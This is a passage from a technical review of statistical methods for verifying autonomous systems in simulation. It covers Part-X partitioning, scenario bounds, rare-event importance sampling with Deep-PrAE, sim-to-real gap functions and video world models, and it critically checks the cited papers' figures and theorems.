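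To label the box, Part-X scatters random points over it and computes μ − 1.96σ and μ + 1.96σ at each point, which requires only the fitted model and no new simulations. It records the lowest value of μ − 1.96σ and the highest value of μ + 1.96σ, repeats this several times with new points and averages each. Part-X labels the box satisfying if the average low value is clearly above zero, and violating if the average high value is clearly below zero. Otherwise it cuts the box into equal pieces along a randomly chosen axis and tests each piece. In the experiments, it stopped cutting once a box's sides were 0.1% of the length of those of D.

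Labels are provisional because Part-X keeps running some tests in labelled boxes, mostly where the model gives failure the highest probability. If new results lower a satisfying box's low value to zero, Part-X removes the label and cuts the box again.

Suppose the braking car's simulator uses a deceleration of 6 m/s², so that 0.73% of D fails, and the Gaussian processes are accurate. The half of D with speeds up to 15 m/s is safe, since its lowest margin is 13.75 m. If Part-X keeps halving the undecided part, alternating between distance and speed, five cuts in total leave one undecided box, with speeds above 18.75 m/s and distances below 45 m. The failure volume is therefore at most that box's share of D, 3.1%, and more cuts would bring this bound closer to 0.73%.

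Using a separate Gaussian process for each box, instead of the single model of the previous section, allows the robustness value to jump from one region to the next, as long as it is smooth within each one. The cuts can gradually isolate the jump.

Part-X can estimate the failure volume by adding up the violating and undecided boxes or by measuring the region where the Gaussian processes predict failure. Pedrielli and colleagues compared the two methods on Himmelblau's function, a standard optimisation test whose "failures" form several separate patches. The boxes added up to between 25% and 32% of the area, depending on the settings, while the Gaussian processes gave about 17.7%, with a standard error below 0.0001 percentage points over 50 repetitions. Plain random sampling with 150,000 points gave 17.03%, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. Chance can't explain the gap between 17.7%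 and 17.03%, so at least one of those figures is wrong, and the close agreement between repetitions is no evidence that Part-X's figure is accurate.

### The theorem on misclassified volume

Pedrielli and colleagues also prove a limit on the volume that Part-X labels wrongly. The proof starts from a result of the machine-learning theorist David McAllester about a single box. Suppose that n random tests from the box all agree with its label. Then, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of tests, the share of the box that contradicts the label is at most

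δ = ( ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1 ) / n,

where P is a prior weight on the label. The theorem multiplies the values of 1 − δ for all the boxes that Part-X has labelled or relabelled. The product is meant to be a lower limit on the probability that the wrongly labelled volume stays within a tolerance set by the user.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- the simulator is deterministic;
- the engineer knows the variance and length scales of each Gaussian process;
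- the initial tests produce a model that passes cross-validation, meaning that it predicts tests left out of the fitting;
- the boxes are independent of one another.

Part-X doesn't meet all of these conditions in practice. It estimates the variance from the tests, and it creates neighbouring boxes by cutting a common parent box based on that parent's test results. The main version of the theorem also assumes that the wrongly labelled volume has stayed within the tolerance so far, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A later version drops this assumption and multiplies in more factors.

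Two steps in the proof are harder to repair. McAllester's result requires random tests, but expected improvement picks each test using earlier results. The proof also treats δ as the probability that the box contains too many errors, but δ limits a share of the box. The two can differ because, for example, 1% of a box can be wrong with probability 1.

Even if we accept the theorem, it guarantees very little at the settings of the main experiment, where Part-X could label a box after 40 tests. With α = 5% and the first term at zero, its most favourable value, δ is 0.28 for such a box. For ten of these boxes, the product of the 1 − δ factors is 0.72^10, or about 4%. Reducing δ to 1% takes about 1,900 tests in a single box, and a whole run was limited to 5,000 tests. Support for Part-X therefore has to come from its experimental results.

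### The F-16 experiment

The main experiment used a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system that pulls the aircraft out of a dive. Each configuration consisted of three starting angles: a roll of 36 to 51 degrees, a pitch that pointed the nose almost straight down, and a yaw of 45 to 67.5 degrees. The aircraft had to stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds. Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times at each of several starting altitudes, with 5,000 tests per run, and compared the results with uniform random sampling.

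| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Uniform runs that found a crash | Failure volume, Part-X (per million) | Failure volume, uniform (per million) | Lowest altitude, Part-X (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 | 679 | −38.46 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 | 2.3 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 4.2 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 | 0 | −0.04 |
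| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 0 | 11.62 |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 61.68 |

The paper gives the size of the uniform sample as 250,000, and the table only makes sense if this was the size of each run rather than the total. At 2,338.0 ft, 15 uniform runs found a crash. Fifteen crashes in 250,000 simulations would be 60 per million, but the reported volume is 2.3 per million. On this reading, Part-X found crashes more often than uniform sampling did, even though uniform sampling used fifty times as many simulations, which is strong evidence that Part-X is a good search method.

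The volume estimates are harder to interpret. At 2,338.5 ft, no run found a crash, yet Part-X estimated the failure volume at 3.1 per million, with an interval from 0 to 8.8 per million. That interval is the mean of the 50 estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, cut off at zero. It describes how much the estimate varies from run to run, so it doesn't bound the true volume.

The last column suggests that the true volume at 2,338.5 ft is zero. Subtracting the lowest altitude from the starting altitude gives a greatest loss of height between 2,338.3 and 2,338.5 ft in every row, with a maximum of 2,338.46 ft. If the loss doesn't depend on the starting altitude, an aircraft that starts at 2,338.5 ft clears the ground by about half an inch in the worst configuration that any run found. Part-X apparently couldn't distinguish such near misses from crashes. At 2,338.0 and 2,338.2 ft, its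 estimates were also higher than those from uniform sampling, so its errors near the boundary were on the cautious side, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Using a higher quantile of the Gaussian process doesn't make the estimate more cautious. The 50%, 95% and 99% quantiles gave identical volumes at every altitude.

At 2,338.0 ft a crash certainly exists, yet the failure volume is only a few per million. Pedrielli and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the volume, in their conclusion, as "the probability that a falsifying input exists".

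Part-X also needs a deterministic simulator, and the 2023 journal version by Pedrielli and colleagues still lists systems with random behaviour as future work. Random testing works whether or not the system behaves randomly, and it needs no model of the robustness value.

### The scenario bound

Suppose an engineer draws N configurations independently from a stated distribution, runs each one, and writes m for the lowest robustness value. If the simulator has random disturbances, every run gets fresh ones. The scenario bound states that the next random test will score at least m with probability at least 1 − ε, and that this holds with confidence

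1 − (1 − ε)^N.

To prove the bound, we rank all possible results from worst to best and mark off the worst share ε. If at least one of the N tests lands in that share, then m lies in it too, and the next test scores below m with probability at most ε. The bound can therefore be wrong only if all N tests miss the worst share. One test misses it with probability at most 1 − ε, and since the tests are independent, all N miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^N.

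For N = 300 and ε = 1%, the confidence is just over 95%. In the braking car example with the original simulated deceleration of 8 m/s², the lowest margin among 300 uniform tests is typically about 7 m. The engineer can then claim that at least 99% of D has a margin of 7 m or more. The claim is correct, since only 0.34% of D has a smaller margin, and it is compatible with the true worst case of 5 m.

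If m is positive, the scenario bound also limits the failure probability to ε. This is the zero-failure rule behind the 299 clean tests in the first section. At 95% confidence, ε is roughly 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

Mandrioli and Maggio (2020), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, applied this bound to programs that change their own behaviour in response to conditions. They took it from scenario theory, a branch of control engineering on optimisation under infinitely many constraints. In their version, each possible test constrains the performance an engineer can promise, and the N tests are a random sample of those constraints.

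They prefer the scenario bound to two older statistical tools: averages with a normal approximation, and extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the worst results. Both older tools require a finite variance and enough tests for the approximation to hold, and there is no general rule for how many tests are enough. The scenario bound holds for any distribution and any N. A test that leaves m unchanged is still useful because it raises the confidence.

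The bound requires independent tests. Mandrioli and Maggio note that consecutive tests on a running system may influence one another, and suggest leaving a delay between them.

### Tests that a search has chosen

The proof of the scenario bound assumes that each test has a probability of at least ε of landing in the worst share of results. A test that an optimiser picks may have a lower probability. Suppose a badly tuned search for the braking car takes 300 short steps around v = 10 and s = 60 and never finds a margin below 45 m. The formula would then give 95% confidence that 99% of D has a margin of at least 45 m, when the true share is about 2%.

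A good search is likely to find a lower m than random tests would, which makes the formula too conservative. But if the search finds no failures, the engineer can't tell from the results whether the search was good.

To remedy this, the engineer draws N fresh configurations at random after the search, independently of its results, and counts how many score below the lowest value the search found. If none do, the zero-failure rule applies, with "failure" now meaning any score below that value. In the first section's example, about 2.1% of D has a margin below the 9.94 m at which the search stopped, so 300 random tests would have had a 99.8% chance of exposing the error.

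If one of the 300 tests fails and the engineer repairs the controller, rerunning the same 300 configurations is no longer a random test of the new controller, because those configurations shaped the repair. The engineer has to draw a new sample to test the new controller.

Engineers can also combine a random sample with a model. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) divides the configuration space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, as Part-X does. It takes its error margins from conformal inference, which in its simplest form measures the model's errors on random tests that were not used to fit it. If 95% of those errors are smaller than some value, the method uses roughly that value as the margin around new predictions. A poor model widens the margins, but the guarantee still holds at its stated level. The guarantee covers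 the next random test from a region, so a region labelled "safe" can still contain a small share of failures. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists several later papers that apply the same technique to systems with random behaviour.

An engineer may want to concentrate tests on dangerous situations and still estimate the probability of failure in ordinary driving. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) do this in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* by sorting driving situations into classes. After t tests without a failure in a class, they estimate its failure probability as 1/(2 + t), a Bayesian formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. They then weight each class by how often it occurs in a particular city. Extra tests in a dangerous class therefore don't distort the overall estimate, and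 when the cars move to another city, only the weights change.

However, the result depends on how many classes the engineer defines. With a single class, 300 clean tests give an estimate of 1/302, or 0.33%. With ten equally common classes and 30 clean tests in each, the estimate is 1/32, or 3.1%, because the formula assumes a failure probability of one half for each class before any tests.

### Failures too rare for random tests

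Random testing becomes impractical when the failure probability has to be very small. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles. If we treat each mile as an independent test, showing at 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse would take about 200 million accident-free miles.

Importance sampling is the usual way to reduce this number. The engineer draws configurations from an altered distribution in which failures are common. Each failure gets a weight equal to its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the altered one, and each run that passes counts as zero. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. The method needs far fewer runs if the altered distribution covers every important kind of failure.

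If the sampling distribution doesn't cover every way the system can fail, the estimated failure probability can be far too low without any sign of trouble. Arief and colleagues prove this for a single normally distributed input with failures at both ends. Suppose the system fails when the input is above 5 or below −4, measured in standard deviations. The total failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the lower end. An engineer who knows only about the upper end centres the sampling distribution on 5. A sample then falls below −4 with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, which in practice means never. The estimate settles near 2.9 in 10 million, about 110 times too low, yet with 10,000 samples its apparent error would be only about 2%.

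This matters for search-based testing because searches tend to find one failure and stay near it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a Gaussian-process search that returns the failures it found, the most likely of those failures, and an estimate of the failure probability. The estimate can be useful, but an engineer who wants to certify a system needs an upper bound on that probability.

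### An upper bound from the shape of the failure set

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, obtains an upper bound on the failure probability by enclosing the failure set in a larger set, called an outer approximation. If the larger set contains every failing configuration, its probability is at least the failure probability.

Like the bounds on the worst case, this enclosure needs an assumption. Deep-PrAE assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a configuration fails, every configuration at least as extreme in all its inputs also fails. A single passing run therefore certifies the whole rectangle of configurations that are no more extreme in any input.

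The braking car meets this assumption, since higher speed and shorter distance always reduce the margin. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², it stops in time at v = 19 m/s and s = 40 m, so it is safe at all speeds in D up to 19 m/s. It also stops in time at v = 20 m/s and s = 45 m, so it is safe at all distances in D from 45 m up. These two runs leave 2.5% of D uncertified, so the failure volume is at most 2.5%, with no confidence level attached. The actual failure volume is 0.73%. Random testing would need 119 runs without a failure to establish the 2.5% bound at 95% confidence.

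Deep-PrAE first collects passing and failing configurations with any search or sampling method and trains a neural network to separate them. It then shifts the network's decision threshold until the region the network classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles certified by passing runs. Everything outside that region forms the outer approximation. A badly trained network makes this set larger and the bound looser, but still valid.

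In the second stage, Deep-PrAE estimates the probability of the outer approximation by importance sampling. This stage avoids the problem of the missed failure type because the network's formula is known, so an optimiser can find all the dominating points, which are the most likely configurations in each part of the set. The altered distribution then covers every one of them. The samples are run only through the network, so this stage needs no simulations. The theorem guarantees that, with enough samples, the estimate has at most a small chosen probability of falling more than a chosen fraction below the true failure probability, p. The required number of samples grows as a power of the logarithm of 1/p, whereas plain random testing needs a number proportional to 1/p. The engineer must know the input distribution, and its tails must be light, like those of a normal distribution.

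Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on a two-input problem with failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. They compared it with the cross-entropy method, which gradually moves a sampling distribution towards the failures. With a single normal distribution, the cross-entropy method found only one of the two dominating points and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which works towards the failures through a series of easier thresholds, underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. Deep-PrAE's upper bound stayed above the true value throughout, even though its first stage used samples from the flawed cross-entropy run.

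*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) added two more problems with known answers. In the first, a point in five dimensions fails if it lies too far from the origin, so the failure set has infinitely many dominating points. The cross-entropy estimates were again too low, even with 75 normal distributions, but Deep-PrAE's bounds were valid. In the second, a ten-step random walk fails if it rises above a set level. The bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

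The driving experiment is closer to a real application. A car follows a human-driven car for 60 seconds, and the driver in front changes acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 inputs. Plain random sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. According to Arief and colleagues, Deep-PrAE can check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain random sampling. The true crash probability is unknown, so the results can't confirm that the upper bound is valid.

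The bound also depends on whether the crashes are monotone in all 15 inputs. The evidence for this is a set of plots that each vary two of the first five inputs and hold all the others fixed. These plots cover 10 of the 105 possible pairs, and Arief and colleagues describe the task only as "close to" monotone. Monotonicity would fail if a more extreme input prevented a crash, which is physically plausible. If the front car brakes harder early on, the car behind also slows down, which could make a later emergency stop less dangerous.

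An advantage of monotonicity over a slope limit or a norm bound is that it allows the robustness value to jump. It can also be refuted with just two runs, one that fails and one that passes with every input more extreme. But no number of tests can confirm it, and many controllers violate it by design. For example, a car that brakes gently for a distant obstacle and fully for a near one may handle the near one better.

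## Measuring how far the simulator is from the real system

A bound computed in simulation on the worst case, the failure volume or the failure probability applies only to the simulated vehicle. To apply it to the real vehicle, an engineer needs to know the simulator gap, which is how far the simulator is from the real system. Researchers define this gap over a whole run, over a single time step, or as a function of the state and the command. For the same vehicle, these definitions can give values that differ by a factor of several hundred.

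### Three definitions of the gap

The whole-run gap compares complete runs. Suppose a real run and a simulated run start in the same state and use the same configuration d. Write x(t) and x̂(t) for their states at time t. In the 2020 Segway study, Akella and colleagues call a simulator accurate, with gap ε and error probability λ, if for every d in D

P( max over t of ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − λ,

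where the probability is over the random disturbances w in the real run. The norm ‖·‖ is a rule that turns the difference between two states into one number.

The condition "for every d" is hard to check by experiment. Pooling paired runs from many configurations, as Akella and colleagues did with 300 pairs, gives an average over configurations, which can hide one where the error always exceeds ε.

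To measure the one-step gap, the engineer puts the simulator into the real system's current state, gives both the same command, and compares them one time step later. The gap is a number Λ that the difference never exceeds, for any state or command. A gap function lets this bound depend on the state and command. For each component i of the state, such as position or speed, γᵢ(x, u) bounds the error after one step from state x under command u.

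Suppose the braking car's real brakes deliver seven eighths of the commanded deceleration, so the car slows at 7 m/s² instead of the simulator's 8. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the one-step error at full braking is 0.1 m/s in speed and 5 millimetres in position. The whole-run gap from 20 m/s is 3.57 m, because the speed error grows at every step and the position error grows with it. The gap function for speed is 0.0125u m/s, where u is the commanded deceleration. It is zero during the half-second before the car brakes, whereas a single number would have to be large enough for full braking at every step.

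The one-step gap doesn't depend on the controller, so an engineer can measure it once and then use it to design and compare controllers. A whole-run gap needs new measurements whenever the controller changes.

### One-step errors on two robots

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) measured one-step gaps on two real robots, a wheeled robot in the Robotarium (a remotely operated test bed at Georgia Tech) and a four-legged walking robot. The paper used the same simple model for both, a "unicycle" that has a position and a heading and is controlled by forward speed and turning rate. The model's time step was 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot and 0.1 seconds for the four-legged robot.

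For each sample, the robot was sent to a random point, where its state was recorded and it was given a random command. One model step later, its position and heading were compared with the model's prediction. The gap is the largest error among all the samples. By the scenario bound, the next error drawn in the same way will probably be no larger. The 600 Robotarium samples gave a gap of 0.198, and with 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of such errors are no larger than that. For the quadruped, which had 100 samples, the gap covers at least 97% of errors at the same confidence. In a larger set of 2,400 Robotarium samples, at least 99.5% of the errors were below 0.198, as the bound predicts.

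The number 0.198 combines metres and radians, so it could be an error of 20 centimetres, 11 degrees, or a mixture. It is also surprisingly large, nearly twice the largest movement the model can predict in one step. In that time, the wheeled robot moves 0.0066 m at its top speed of 0.2 m/s and turns 0.10 radians at its top turning rate. If the real robot keeps to the same limits, a model that always predicted no movement would have had a smaller worst error.

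Akella and colleagues then added the gap to the unicycle model as random noise. At each step, the model shifts the predicted state by an amount drawn uniformly from all shifts no larger than the gap. They tested controllers on this model in random layouts of obstacles and goals, with up to 200 steps per run. A controller passed if 300 random runs supported a success probability of at least 99% at 95% confidence. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for the two robots. Testing so many raises the chance that a bad controller passes by luck, but 20,000 further simulated runs of the final controllers confirmed the 99% figure.

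The printed gap is hard to reconcile with that success rate. With an ordinary Euclidean norm, noise of size 0.198 typically moves the robot about 9 centimetres along each axis per step. After 20 steps the robot would typically be 40 centimetres off course along each axis, about the width of one cell in the obstacle grid, but it can drive only 13 centimetres in that time. No controller could steer reliably around obstacles under such noise, so the noise in the experiment was presumably smaller than the printed formula implies.

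On hardware, the wheeled robot completed 40 further random tests and the quadruped 10, all without failure. At 95% confidence, these runs rule out failure probabilities above 7.2% for the wheeled robot and above 26% for the quadruped. They are good evidence that the controllers work, but they can't confirm a 99% success rate.

### From one step to a whole run

The theorem in the 2022 study covers a single step, but a test run had up to 200. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, the union bound limits the chance that at least one of 200 steps does so to 200 × 0.5%, or 100%, so it gives no guarantee. Even if the errors were independent, the probability that all 200 steps stay within the gap would be 0.995^200, or 37%. For the quadruped, with a 3% chance per step, it would be 0.2%.

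An engineer who wants 95% for a whole run of 200 steps from the union bound has to reduce the chance per step to 0.025%, which takes about 12,000 samples. Comparing whole runs gives the same percentage, at the same 95% confidence, with only 59 pairs. However, 59 runs still contain 11,800 steps, and the engineer has to repeat them for every new controller.

Even when every step stays within the gap, the errors can add up. Suppose that one step of the simulated system, with its controller, multiplies any existing difference between two states by at most a factor L. The deviation e then obeys

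e(k + 1) ≤ L·e(k) + Λ,

and after k steps it is at most Λ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)). After 200 steps this comes to about 10Λ for L = 0.9, 200Λ for L = 1, and 632Λ for L = 1.01. A one-step gap is therefore much more useful for a system whose controller actively shrinks deviations.

Random noise hides this build-up. If the error along one axis is drawn uniformly between −Λ and Λ at each step, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and their sum after 200 steps without correction has a standard deviation of about 8Λ. A constant error of size Λ adds up to 200Λ. Real errors are often constant; for example, a robot with one worn wheel always veers to the same side. The noisy model allows a run in which every error points the same way, but 20,000 random runs would practically never include one. The 2022 study proves that the real next state probably lies in the set of states the noise can reach.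 It doesn't prove that the real errors have the same distribution as the noise, and the controller's 99% success rate depends on that distribution.

Another difficulty is that the 99.5% figure refers to random positions and random commands, but a controller chooses its own. It may spend much of its time turning sharply near obstacles, and if the errors are largest there, the error could exceed the gap on most of its steps. Taking the samples from the controller's own runs would solve this, but the gap would then depend on the controller.

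### Gap functions with no exceptions

Both the averaging and the rare exceptions disappear if the bound holds for every state and command and the controller can withstand any error within it. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) tried to find such a bound in the form of a gap function. They compared a simple mathematical model with a high-fidelity simulator (a detailed physics program such as PyBullet or Gazebo), which they assumed closely matches reality. They did not test any hardware.

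Write mᵢ(x, u) for the model's prediction of component i after one step, and sᵢ(x, u) for the simulator's result. The ideal gap function solves a "robust programme", which makes ηᵢ as small as possible subject to

γᵢ(x, u) ≤ ηᵢ and |sᵢ(x, u) − mᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u) for every x and u.

This problem can't be solved directly, because there are infinitely many states and sᵢ is known only at those where the simulator has been run. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore solve a sampled version. They choose N states so that every possible state lies within ε of one of them, and run the model and the simulator from each with every command on a finite list. They also restrict γᵢ to a weighted sum of simple functions, such as 1, x₁ and x₁². Finding the best weights is then a routine optimisation problem.

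The fitted function is guaranteed to bound the error only at the sampled states. To extend the bound to other states, Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the error has a Lipschitz constant L₁ and the fitted function has a Lipschitz constant L₂. Moving from a sampled state to any state within ε can raise the error by at most L₁ε and lower the fitted function by at most L₂ε, so adding (L₁ + L₂)ε to the fitted function gives a valid bound everywhere. As with a grid of tests, this depends on a correct Lipschitz constant. They advertise "100% correctness guarantees" but estimate L₁ from data.

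In the first case study, a pendulum had to stay within a range of 0.2 radians. In the second, a wheeled Turtlebot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. With controllers designed for the simple model alone, the pendulum left its range in the simulator and the Turtlebot hit an obstacle. New controllers that accounted for the gap function succeeded in both cases.

The certified gaps are too large to explain that success. The Turtlebot moves at most 1 centimetre per step, and its certified gap is about 6 centimetres. An error of that size in the wrong direction at every step would push the robot into an obstacle whatever the controller did. The pendulum's angle changes by at most 0.0025 radians per step, and its gap is about 0.0076, so worst-case errors would drive it out of its range within 40 steps. Either the controller design used smaller gaps than the printed ones or the guarantee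 doesn't hold.

About 90% of the pendulum's gap of 0.0076 radians comes from the Lipschitz correction, and the rest is measured difference. The printed function matches a sampling distance of 0.0056, although the text gives 0.0022. At a distance of 0.0022, the largest gap is 0.0048 radians, which is still almost twice the largest movement.

Finer sampling also quickly increases the number of simulated steps. The Turtlebot study gives a sampling distance of 0.0087 over a floor of 10 by 10 metres and all headings. Covering that space takes at least 228 million states and, with 441 commands for each, about 100 billion simulated steps. Finishing in the reported 7.3 hours on one desktop computer would require almost 4 million steps per second. Perhaps Sangeerth and colleagues sampled only the heading, which would take about 160,000 steps and would be reasonable on a floor that is the same everywhere.

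### Neural and stochastic versions

A poor choice of simple functions makes the fitted bound unnecessarily large. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can take almost any shape. They limited the network's Lipschitz constant during training so they could still extend the bound beyond the samples.

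They tested this on a pendulum in PyBullet and on a robot in Gazebo whose Mecanum wheels let it drive in any direction. The learned bounds for the robot were at most 0.11 m and 0.08 m along the two axes. But they had set the network's Lipschitz constant to 10, for which their formula adds a correction of about 0.197 m. The total for the first axis can therefore reach 0.31 m, slightly more than the 0.3 m that the robot can travel in one step. The network may have fitted the errors more closely, but the correction for its steepness was larger than any reduction in the bound that the closer fit could give. As before, the controllers that ignored the gap failed in the simulator and those that allowed for it succeeded.

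These methods assume that the simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested the 2024 Turtlebot controller, which had a stated guarantee of 100%, in a Gazebo simulation with random variation. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

Their new gap function bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result. They estimate this average from 1,000 repetitions for each state and command, and allow for the remaining error with Chebyshev's inequality. If single results have a variance of at most M, the chance that the average of n results is off by more than δ is at most M/(nδ²). A controller using this gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, which suggests a collision probability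 below 0.3% from that point, at 95% confidence.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker, as it covers only the average trajectory. Sangeerth and colleagues leave guarantees for individual runs to future work. They give the guarantee a probability of 95.95% for the Turtlebot and 93.8% for the pendulum, but their proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, not to all those in a run at once.

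The Turtlebot figure of 95.95% also doesn't follow from the printed inputs. With the stated variance limits of 0.007 for each position coordinate and 0.0101 for the heading, the formula gives about 57%. One of the estimated Lipschitz constants is impossible too. In the mathematical model, the new x-coordinate equals the old one plus a small movement, so its constant must be at least 1, but the estimate is 0.0151. Anyone can catch this mistake by checking the estimate against the model's known equation, but the same mistake would be much harder to notice for the simulator or a real robot.

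A model's error relative to the real system is at most its error relative to the simulator plus the simulator's own error. None of the three studies measured the simulator's error. In principle, the same method could compare the model with hardware directly, and Sangeerth and colleagues plan to try this. But someone would have to place a real robot in each sampled state and try every command.

### Simulators learned from video

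Some of the newest simulators are world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. They contain no equations of motion. An engineer can connect the robot's controller, called a policy in this field, to the world model and watch the generated video to check whether the robot completes its task. This is attractive for scenes with soft objects or people, which are hard to describe in a physics program.

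The usual evidence that a world model is accurate is that policies' success rates in it rise and fall with their real ones. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model preserved the ranking of different policies, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate. A larger study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using a modified version of the video generator Veo and over 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

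The two most common statistics in this literature are the Pearson correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit. MMRV measures how badly the world model misranks policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the world model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these values over all policies. An MMRV of 0 means the ranking is perfect.

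Neither the correlation nor the MMRV bounds the error in the predicted success rates. If three policies really succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of runs, and a world model predicts 90%, 80% and 70%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, even though every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. Such an error is acceptable for choosing the best policy, the use that the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) emphasises, but not for certifying one. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) names agreement with a policy's real "risk profile" as a goal alongside ranking, but its main formula is again a correlation.

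World models often err on the optimistic side. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models compared made tasks look easier than they were, though real success was measured over only five runs per task and policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates and describes how invented successes distort other models' predictions. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a straight-line fit put existing models' predicted success rate at 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds, because the generated videos showed completed grasps where the robot had missed the object. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These figures are relative to a conventional simulator, so the error relative to a real robot is unknown.

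*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies in 90 matched sessions each. The world model received the first image and the policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. The result shows only that the model can predict the outcome of given actions. In a full simulation, a small error in one image can change the next action, which changes the next image.

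Paired runs like these could bound the real failure probability if the researchers counted false passes, in which the simulated run passes but the real run fails. Every real failure is paired with either a simulated failure or a false pass, so the real failure probability is at most the simulated failure probability plus the probability of a false pass, which a correlation coefficient doesn't provide. If 90 independent paired runs of one policy contained no false pass, the probability of a false pass would be below 3.3% at 95% confidence, for situations drawn from the same distribution.

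A simulator that agrees with the real system on one set of policies may not agree on another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Technical settings can also change the ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies in five world models. When the researchers reduced the refinement passes per video to two, some of the models reversed the real order of two policies. Search-based testing is especially exposed to such errors because an optimiser looks for unusual situations, which are rare in the training recordings.

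Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested whether a simulated car goes where the controller steers it. They gave 400 driving commands to two world models, Vista and Epona, and used a separate network to reconstruct the car's path from the generated video. Vista carried out the right manoeuvre in 33% of cases and Epona in 54%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 m, half the width of a lane, for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. The braking car needs 3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so Vista's average error would exceed 1.8 m before the car stopped. Vista still scored better than Epona on image quality.

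These distances resemble a whole-run gap, but they are averages over 400 clips and not bounds. They also measure the distance from the commanded path instead of a real car's path, and the reconstruction itself is off by 0.77 m on real video. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence that a world model should reach in turn:

- the video looks realistic;
- the simulated world responds to the controller's actions;
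- the developers state the conditions and the length of run for which the model is valid, and the model refuses inputs outside them;
- engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's;
- results in the simulator correlate with real results.

Their own measurements reach the second level and part of the third. The levels are in a sensible order, but even the highest requires only a correlation, so a world model could reach it and still overestimate every success rate.

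World models are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace, ran policies in the resulting scenes, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on a real robot. Once a failure also occurs on hardware, the accuracy of the world model no longer matters. If the search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the model may have wrongly predicted success.

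Another line of work uses a learned model only for the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps known equations for the vehicle's motion and trains a network to produce the camera image for each state. The method can then calculate a set that contains every possible trajectory of the combined system. On a four-dimensional balancing task, it determined whether the requirement holds from each starting state, except for 8.18% of them. The proof applies to the system with the artificial camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that the guarantee from a related method holds for the real system "to the extent that this model is faithful".

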